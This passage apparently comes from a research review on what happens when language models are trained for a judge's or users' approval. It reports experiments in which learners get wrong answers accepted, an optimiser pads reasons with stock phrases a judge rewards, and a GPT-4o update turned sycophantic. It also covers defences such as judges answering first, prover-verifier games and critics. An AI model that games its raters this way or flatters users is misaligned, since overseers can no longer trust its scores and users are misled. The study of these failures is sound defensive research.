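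The programming results are less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the learner's input, and a limit of 384 tokens on the programs may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the programming task is weaker evidence about explanations, because the program is itself the answer, with no separate argument for it. The study's evidence is therefore sounder on code with hidden faults than on explanations.

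Nobody appears to have repeated the human judgements with the corrected set-up or with a stronger model. Other researchers have tested people on model solutions, but those models were trained specifically to deceive a checker. In the corrected run, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether people would find those more convincing than the untrained model's mistakes.

### Selecting political arguments for their effect

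The claims in a political argument can be true or false even though political opinions rarely have gold labels. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how the accuracy of such claims changes when developers make models more persuasive. It was released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models.

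The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for, so it couldn't change sides and could only argue better. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is their average rating after the conversation minus that of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation. A language model with web search checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

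One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the conversational model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-n selection shifts the model's output distribution fairly little, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats per reply for 12 candidates.

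| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies, two Llama 3.1 models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Same models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, compatible with zero | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Instructions had a similar effect. The average persuasive effect was 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when they were told to supply facts and evidence. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

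Being false doesn't seem to have made claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and false claims had no detectable advantage over true ones. The more persuasive models were probably less accurate because they had to produce more facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

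Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy. The largest fall in accuracy in the table, between two versions of GPT-4o, is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how their training differed. The best evidence about optimisation is the controlled comparison with the reward model, where the loss of accuracy was small. That comparison measured whether the claims in an explanation were true. The researchers assigned the positions to be argued, so the experiment can't show whether selection for persuasion makes models choose worse positions.

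### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that models can learn to mislead when companies train them on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI came close to such a case in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

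OpenAI described the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

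User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, and the company's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive response from users. It had used similar evidence to train the model and to check the result. If users rate agreeable responses more highly, a trial based on what users like is a poor way to detect that a model has become too agreeable.

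The episode shows that a large developer can optimise partly for approval and get behaviour it considers worse. It is much weaker evidence about correctness. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so the effect of the thumbs-up reward alone is unknown. A sycophantic model may well tell users that their mistaken answers are right, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model answered correctly before or after the update. Testing whether the update made wrong answers more convincing would require people to judge gold-labelled answers from both versions, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

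## What optimising for a model judge's approval does to the judge

Having people judge labelled answers from before and after training is slow and expensive. When the rater is a language model, researchers can run the same test on thousands of answers, at any stage of training, and check whether other judges make the same mistakes. Two experiments from 2026 did this on GSM8K problems. In July, Zhou trained models on their own verdicts, and in October, Wang trained small models against separate, fixed judges.

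### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model that accepted 65% of its own wrong answers before training. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. When the model accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair. Zhou then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to make the accepted answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. Zhou ran this cycle twice, repeated the whole experiment three times, and checked the final answers to 1,319 test questions against a key that the model never saw.

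The model accepted 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards. Its accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% afterwards, so the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy grew from 51 points to 74. In longer runs of five cycles, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still showed no clear change.

Zhou gives full acceptance rates for one of the three runs. In that run, the model went from accepting 65% of its wrong answers to 91%, while it accepted about 96% of the right ones throughout. Its discrimination, the gap between those two rates, fell from 31 percentage points to 6. After training, knowing that the model had accepted an answer multiplied the odds that the answer was right by only 1.07, which raises a 20% chance to 21%.

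Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge instead of a more convincing writer. Zhou checked this by having the untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those from before and 89% of those from after. The figure rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The judge was the same in each comparison, so the answers must have changed. The wrong answers accepted after training were on average shorter than those accepted before, and no more elaborate. They were cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

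### Judges that took no part in the training

Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted an answer only if all three models did. Each table cell gives the figure before and after training, for the same run as above. The rates for right answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination |
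|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the learner itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 31.3 → 5.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 36.0 → 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 37.7 → 16.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 20.7 → 5.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 27.0 → 8.2 points |
| Panel of three | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% | 31.1 → 8.6 points |

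Every judge lost more than half its discrimination between right and wrong answers, although the learner had trained only on its own approval. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, almost all of the loss came from accepting more wrong answers. The Llama judge also accepted fewer right answers, which accounts for about half of its loss. The panel's 55% comes from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones.

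Zhou explains the panel's failure by supposing that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a learner's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead they do so 36.5% of the time, because a plausible answer is likely to get past all of them. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them, and a majority vote would accept 97%.

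Zhou proves that if each judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate under any voting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. The proof doesn't cover judges that check something other than plausibility, such as whether a program runs.

The measured rates support part of this explanation. Before training, judges with the same acceptance rates but unrelated mistakes would all have accepted 24% of the wrong answers, whereas the panel accepted 44%. After training, they would have accepted 47%, and the panel accepted 55%. Shared mistakes therefore added 20 points before training but only 8 afterwards, when the panel failed mainly because each member was accepting so many wrong answers. Training for one judge's approval also led the other judges to accept more wrong answers, which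 is better evidence of a shared weakness. After training, the whole panel accepted wrong answers to 255 questions where it had not unanimously accepted the earlier answer, and on 117 of these, no member had accepted it.

A panel can still help with ordinary outputs. On programs from a model that hadn't trained on any judge's ratings, three judges separately accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the faulty programs, and together they accepted 16%. That is 2.4 times the share they would accept if their mistakes were unrelated, but still less than the strictest judge accepted alone.

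Training the learner to win the panel's approval removed most of the panel's value as a judge on the mathematics problems. The panel accepted 41% of the learner's wrong answers before this training and 73% afterwards. For a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel, the figure rose from 56% to 85%. The learner's accuracy didn't change. When the Qwen learner was trained against the Llama judge alone, the final gap was 40 points, compared with 61 points for self-judging on the same questions. Zhou counts this as a failed defence, though a gap a third smaller is a real difference. Some of that difference may be because the Llama judge was stricter from the start.

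### Where little or nothing happened

In Zhou's experiments, the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth came close to its upper limit only when the learner answered without reasoning. When the learner used reasoning, both the limit and the gap were much smaller, and the judge was slightly too strict on TruthfulQA.

These comparisons don't show that accuracy alone made the difference, because turning reasoning on also changes the explanations the judge reads, and TruthfulQA is a different kind of task. A high ceiling also doesn't always mean a large gap. On hard competition problems, where the same model got 64% right with reasoning, the ceiling was 36 points but the gap before any training was only 9.

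The judge's initial strictness also matters. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on its own verdicts, initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, and the gap between its pass rate and accuracy grew less than Qwen's did. This makes sense because a strict judge seldom picks a wrong answer as the winner of a training pair.

Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts five times. In three runs, its pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the share of wrong answers accepted rose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes another experiment in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. There the learner had found a much cruder trick, giving empty answers, which made up 88% of the wrong answers the judge accepted.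 A developer who trains with a judge once and sees no problem may therefore see one the next time.

### Twelve pairings of learner and judge

Wang's learners were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote out their working before they answered. After learning from 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. Wang then trained them with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the method that Rad and colleagues modelled. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same problem. At each step, the learner wrote eight answers to each of eight problems.

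The table lists the pairings in descending order of the judge's initial AUC. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. The acceptance rates come from answers written during training, and accuracy comes from the held-out problems.

| Judge | Learner | Initial AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
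|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 33% → 11% |
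| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 61% → 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% | 91% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |

Accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, and by step 150 it had fallen by at least 8 points in eight of the twelve pairings. Meanwhile, the judges approved more of the held-out answers. When Qwen2.5-3B judged the smaller learner, for instance, the pass rate rose from 57% to 91%.

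To compare judges that began with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of each judge's initial resistance had disappeared:

loss of resistance = (later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate).

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first rejected 78% of the larger learner's wrong answers and later only 46%, a relative loss of 41%. With the same learner, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge lost 97% of its initial rejection rate. Across the twelve pairings, the Spearman rank correlation between initial AUC and relative loss was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to lose less, though the interval also allows a weak relation.

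Within each family of models, the larger judge lost less of its resistance, but size predicted the loss poorly across families. With the smaller learner, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge lost 37% of its resistance, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge lost 67%, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge lost 85%.

Most of the errors the judges missed were ordinary. In a sample of 220 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong but the judges had accepted, the most common first error was a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by faulty arithmetic (54) and misread quantities (28). In one of the problems, Bernie buys two chocolates a week at $3 each and could buy them elsewhere for $2 each. The learner used the $3 price for both shops and concluded that he would save nothing, and a Llama judge accepted the answer.

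Some of these answers would not have fooled other judges. Llama-3.2-3B was somewhat more likely to accept wrong answers that the two larger Qwen judges had accepted, but hardly more likely to accept those that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had accepted. The weakness that Zhou found in all the judges may therefore be less general when a learner trains against a very weak judge.

### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

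Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the learner. This suggests that a judge's safety depends on how much stronger it is than the learner, so judges would have to improve as fast as the systems they rate. Alternatively, the judge's own quality may matter most, in which case a good judge would resist reward hacking about equally well with weaker and stronger learners.

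Changing only the judge can't show whether its ability or its lead over the learner determines how long it resists, because a weaker judge also has a smaller lead. Wang therefore planned two comparisons in which the better judge had the smaller lead. In one, the smaller learner trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters and the larger learner against one with 7 billion. The 3-billion-parameter judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as its learner, and the other judge had 4.9 times as many. The 3-billion-parameter judge also had the larger lead when Wang compared each judge's AUC with its learner's accuracy. If the lead determined how long a judge resists, this judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. Instead, it lost half its resistance after about 26 steps, and the 7-billion-parameter judge after about 90. The second comparison showed a smaller difference in the same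 direction, with the judge that had the larger lead losing half its resistance after about 19 steps and the better judge after about 37.

These results count against the idea that the lead alone matters, but twelve pairings can't separate the two explanations. Wang's measure of the lead is the judge's AUC minus the learner's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale. There were only two learners, so the lead is the AUC minus one of two constants, and any measure that tracks one will partly track the other. The time a judge took to lose 30% of its resistance had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the lead, but both intervals include zero. AUC also depends on the learner. The same 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller learner's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's.

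Wang also barely tested the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its learner, and it was nearly as accurate, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems compared with the learner's 61%. Kenton and colleagues did weaken a judge further and found that their learner exploited it sooner, but this reduced both the judge's quality and its lead over the learner, so either change could explain the result. A better test would use one judge to train many learners, ranging from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

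A judge that scores well before training may still give unreliable ratings during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to check mathematical answers, that was very accurate on a fixed test. During reinforcement learning, its ratings diverged from those of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a reference, and training eventually collapsed. The version without fine-tuning didn't have this problem. Wang therefore limits the finding about AUC to judges not specially trained for the task.

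### How much accuracy was there to gain?

When the reward was correctness, Wang's larger learner gained 5.4 points and the smaller one showed no detectable gain. Each result comes from two runs, and the smaller learner lost 0.8 points in one and gained 5.2 in the other. Accuracy rose by 3 points in Zhou's gold-reward control. Even a perfect judge would therefore have produced only a small gain with these training recipes.

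Models from the same family as Zhou's learner solved most of these problems with reasoning, but Zhou told the learner to return its final answer and then a trace of its working. If it followed that order, it chose its answer before explaining it, so better working couldn't lead to a better answer. The experiment shows how training changes explanations when answers are hard to improve, but it doesn't show what a learner would do if it could improve both.

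The controls are more informative about the other changes. In Zhou's experiment, rewarding correctness moved the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth by less than one point, so the inflated ratings came from training on those verdicts, not from training in general. In Wang's experiment, the smaller learner still had 32% accuracy after 150 steps of training on correctness, so the training recipe itself can't have caused the fall to 2% and 9% against the weakest judges.

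The judges also had little room to reason. Zhou's judge was told to solve the problem independently, but it had at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation. Wang's judge answered with a single word. Wahi found that a judge of code agreed with reference scores more often when it wrote its reasons first, so Zhou's and Wang's judges probably performed below their best. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the learner's made a large difference in Zhou's experiments.

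### Stock phrases in a contract reviewer's reasons

Most of these judges gave one verdict on a whole response. A case that Wahi reported in September 2026 comes closer to rating an explanation by itself. A language model reviewed contract clauses. It decided whether each clause broke the rules, identified the offending passage and wrote a reason. The decision, passage and reason received separate scores. A judge scored the reason by deciding whether it matched one that a human reviewer had written. Another model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's instructions and kept changes that improved the scores.

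The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser produced instructions that made the reviewing model open every reason with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi says the model became no more precise at finding defects. Nobody had told the optimiser about the judge's preference, and it changed only the instructions, not the model's weights.

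A separate reward for explanations might be expected to produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. Wahi gives no figures for precision before and after. Each set of clauses whose reasons were scored had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. With so few cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No fraction of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates must cover different numbers of cases.

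The initial score may also have been too low. In another example, the reviewing model correctly objected to a revenue target in a services agreement because the contractor didn't control revenue. The human reviewer had objected that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's reason because it lacked a standard phrase. If the judge often did this, some of the later passes were correct, even though the preamble raised the score without improving the reasons.

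### Stronger judges and larger models

Zhou's and Wang's papers are preprints. Zhou and Wang both trained their learners only on GSM8K, which is easy for today's leading models. Zhou's largest learner had 14 billion parameters and Wang's had 1.5 billion. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all of Wang's computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang checked the figures and read every sampled answer, but an AI agent alone classified the errors.

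*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports the clearest contrary result, in which a judge's ratings worked as well as the answer key. The judge was built on a 27-billion-parameter model, so it was much stronger than its 1.7-billion-parameter learner. Over 100 steps, the learner's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. An ordinary judge built on the same large model raised it to 75.5%. The main judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the learner's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of inflated ratings.

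High initial accuracy doesn't fully explain this. The researchers also trained the learner for 50 steps on problems it usually failed, where only 17% of its answers were right. That left as much room for inflation as in Zhou's main experiment, yet the judge accepted only 9% to 10% of the wrong answers throughout, and accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points. The judge's average score was 0.28, which is too high but far below the 94% pass rate in Zhou's experiment. The researchers' own company built the judge, and each result comes from one run. Longer training might have exposed weaknesses, but some of Wang's judges had lost most of their resistance well before step 50.

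At larger scale, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, and accuracy rose before it fell. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a complete system whose developer used a judge in training. The judge compared answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, and scores rose by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 2.7 on mathematics. These are selected gains, the reward had other components, and the developers used the model from step 20 to limit drift. The results suggest that brief training for a judge's approval can accompany better choices, but they don't show how much of the improvement the judge caused.

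Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so studies of them often treat a stronger model's ratings as the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) trained learners against judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had a 120-billion-parameter model rate the results. The training judges' ratings rose whether or not those judges reasoned, but the larger model's ratings rose only when they did. Wang notes that the learners got those higher ratings partly with adversarial outputs, which would mean that the larger model was vulnerable to some of the same tricks as the training judges.

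*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends using a stronger model as the standard by pointing out that a fixed bias shifts all its ratings equally. Such a bias can't make its ratings fall while those of the training judge rise, so a growing difference between the two is a sign of reward hacking. But the bias can change. If Zhou had used the 14-billion-parameter judge as the standard instead of an answer key, the learner's accuracy would have appeared to rise from about 65% to 80%, when it was actually about 20% both times.

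## Ways to keep ratings tied to correctness

Zhou's and Wang's judges had little evidence besides the learner's own solution. To address this, a developer can make the judge work out an answer before using the learner's, train it on solutions written to fool it, or reward a second model for pointing out mistakes. Each remedy has worked in some experiments, but each needs something that developers may lack, such as a judge that can solve the problems or many gold labels.

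### Answering before judging

The 4-billion-parameter judge in Zhou's main experiment accepted 71.9% of the trained learner's wrong answers even when Zhou told it to recompute them. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the learner's, though it could still see the learner's solution. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, or about one answer in a sample of 128 questions, and its own answers were right 97% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge improved almost as much. Its discrimination rose from 8 points to 91, and it accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

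In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the learner's solution and accepts the learner's answer only if it matches the judge's own. On all 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, both before and after the learner's training.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Zhou turns this into a bound:

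false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the share of problems the judge solves correctly among those the learner got wrong. For this judge the limit is about 7%, far below the 72% it accepted when it was only told to recompute.

The restriction to problems the learner got wrong matters when the learner is good. Suppose the learner solves 900 of 1,000 problems and the judge solves 930. If both find the same problems hard, 50 of the judge's 70 mistakes might be on the 100 problems the learner got wrong. The judge's false-positive rate could then be as high as 50%, although its overall error rate is 7%.

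Zhou also used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the blind judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge had come to accept 89% on the same questions. The new reward kept the ratings accurate but hardly changed the learner's accuracy, which even gold rewards had improved only slightly.

The method also worked on answers from Gemma-3-12B in two of the runs where training had inflated its ratings. A Qwen judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it read the solutions, but only 0.5% and 1% when it solved the problems blind. Some of this difference may come from longer reasoning, since the blind solver could use up to 2,048 tokens, while Zhou limited judges that read the solutions to 256.

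### What answering first costs

When the judge answers without seeing the explanation, the learner can't raise the rating by making the explanation more persuasive. But the judge must be able to solve the problem itself. Zhou's judge was far better at the task than the learner because only the judge could reason. A developer with such a judge could use its answers instead of the learner's.

Ratings are harder to tie to correctness when the learner is better than the judge. Suppose the judge always gives the same answer to the same question and is right 70% of the time. The learner then earns the most reward by predicting the judge's answers, including the wrong ones, because it would lose reward for answering correctly where the judge is wrong. Its pass rate would be 100% and its accuracy 70%.

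Zhou also found that the effect of answering first depended on the judge's ability when judges chose the best of 16 programs written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Answering first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

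If judges can see the solution while answering, their answers are also less certain to be independent of it. Cai and colleagues told judges of image questions to answer first, and this helped only some of the judges. The method also needs answers that a program or judge can match exactly, and two good essays or two valid proofs rarely match.

### Training a judge on solutions meant to fool it

A judge can also learn to resist misleading solutions by training on them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-family models in a game based on an idea by Anil and others. A *prover* writes solutions and a smaller *verifier* scores them. Depending on its instructions, the prover is either *helpful* and tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or *sneaky* and tries to get incorrect ones accepted.

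The goal is a game with both completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means the helpful prover always gives the right answer and the verifier always accepts it. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is much stricter than a low false-positive rate on ordinary mistakes, because it also covers the most persuasive wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, the game with the verifier moving first has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real language models don't meet that assumption, so the experiments aim only for high completeness and soundness.

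Each round of training has two stages. The verifier first learns from labelled solutions, half correct and half incorrect, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that fixed verifier on separate problems. In the next round, both models restart from their original weights, but the verifier also trains on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.

The prover's reward depends on its role, the gold label, and how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for that problem. The scores in this table are invented.

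| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward for helpful prover | Reward for sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong and convincing | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right or wrong, unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for an unconvincing correct solution than for a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier didn't rise consistently. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

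With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers, including one rewarded only for a high score. After its first round of training, a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size was not beaten by any of these provers within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the last of five rounds. Verifiers one ten-thousandth of the prover's size were too weak to be useful. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, which Kirchner and colleagues suggest is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

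### Whether people can check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was correct. A prover trained only on gold labels solved the most problems, but its solutions worked through each question in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from the untrained model, especially on problems the prover couldn't reliably solve. This fits Wen and colleagues' gold-reward control, where better answers came with unpersuasive arguments.

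The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round. By the end, their accuracy was about the same as on solutions from the untrained model, which solved fewer problems. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

Part of the contractors' improvement could come from the helpful prover being right more often. If the contractors saw right and wrong solutions in the proportions the prover produced, those inclined to accept solutions would have given more correct verdicts without judging any better. But this can't explain the difference between the two training methods, because the prover trained only on correctness was right even more often, and people judged its solutions less accurately.

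The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. The mistakes became harder to spot; one solution, for example, was correct except for a single wrong equation. So for people, the training improved completeness but reduced soundness. The evidence for the decline comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may have had design flaws.

The method needs gold labels to train the verifier and reward both provers, so it can't directly replace ratings where no labels exist. Kirchner and colleagues hope that provers trained on labelled problems will also write checkable solutions elsewhere, but they tested only grade-school mathematics. They also suggest having one model solve the problem in any way that works and another turn that reasoning into a clear justification. This might avoid the loss of accuracy, but a wrong answer could still get a convincing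 explanation, because the explanation would be written to support an answer already chosen.

In a simpler scheme, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and let each run continue until accuracy dropped below 20%. They then added labelled solutions from each run to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but people's judgements didn't improve significantly in another pilot study. Collecting fresh labels can therefore protect a judge for a while, even without separate helpful and sneaky roles.

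### Rewarding sound steps

A *process reward* rates each step of a solution separately. In the problem about Randy's, Peter's and Quincy's pictures, the learner would lose reward for the faulty last sum but not for the two correct steps before it. Kirchner and colleagues used gold labels for final answers, which they contrast with the work of Lightman and others, who relied on expensive human supervision of individual steps.

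When a rater judges a solution step by step, errors add up. Suppose the rater judges each step independently, accepting 98% of sound steps and 10% of false ones, and a solution passes only if every step does. A sound ten-step solution passes 82% of the time, and one with a single false step passes 8% of the time. A sound twenty-step solution passes only 67% of the time. A rater strict enough to catch most false steps may therefore reject many right answers.

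The learner can also exploit step ratings. If training leads it to a kind of false step that the rater accepts 90% of the time, the wrong ten-step solution passes 75% of the time instead of 8%. Rating steps makes it harder to hide a mistake in a long solution, but only if the rater recognises the mistake. Faulty arithmetic is easier to recognise than a wrong plan, because every calculation after a wrong plan can be correct. A wrong plan was the most common first error in Wang's sample of wrongly accepted answers.

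The grade-school results of Uesato and colleagues show that step ratings can be quite accurate before the learner has had much chance to exploit them. But asking for visible steps is not enough on its own. Kenton and colleagues had a learner number its steps and keep them short, while the judge still gave one verdict on the final answer. The learner's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without this format. They suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

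### Adding a critic

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. Suppose a judge scores a right solution at 0.90 and a more polished wrong one at 0.95. A critic then writes three objections to each solution, and the judge scores the solution again with each objection shown separately. The right solution gets 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the wrong one gets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The right solution now scores higher both on average (0.73 against 0.53) and under the strongest objection (0.6 against 0.2).

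Adding a critic helps only if its objections lower the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones. When an answer contains a real mistake, the critic can point to something the judge can check, but the critic might also invent convincing mistakes. If it does so equally well for right and wrong answers, the judge becomes stricter without becoming more accurate.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested this in training with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class learner and a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled AIME problems, which come from an American mathematics competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The learner initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

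The same model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, with different instructions for each. The critic saw the solution but not the hidden reasoning behind it, and its critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge then read the solution and the critique. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The critic therefore got a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

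| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Gold label | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the gold label. That percentage is rough because it depends on a single training run with gold labels. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty because they counted several answers to the same problem.

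The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy and the Matthews correlation between verdicts and gold labels fell. Adding the critic kept the correlation stable for much longer and accuracy near its peak. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy peaks, so this stability is more useful than the extra two points.

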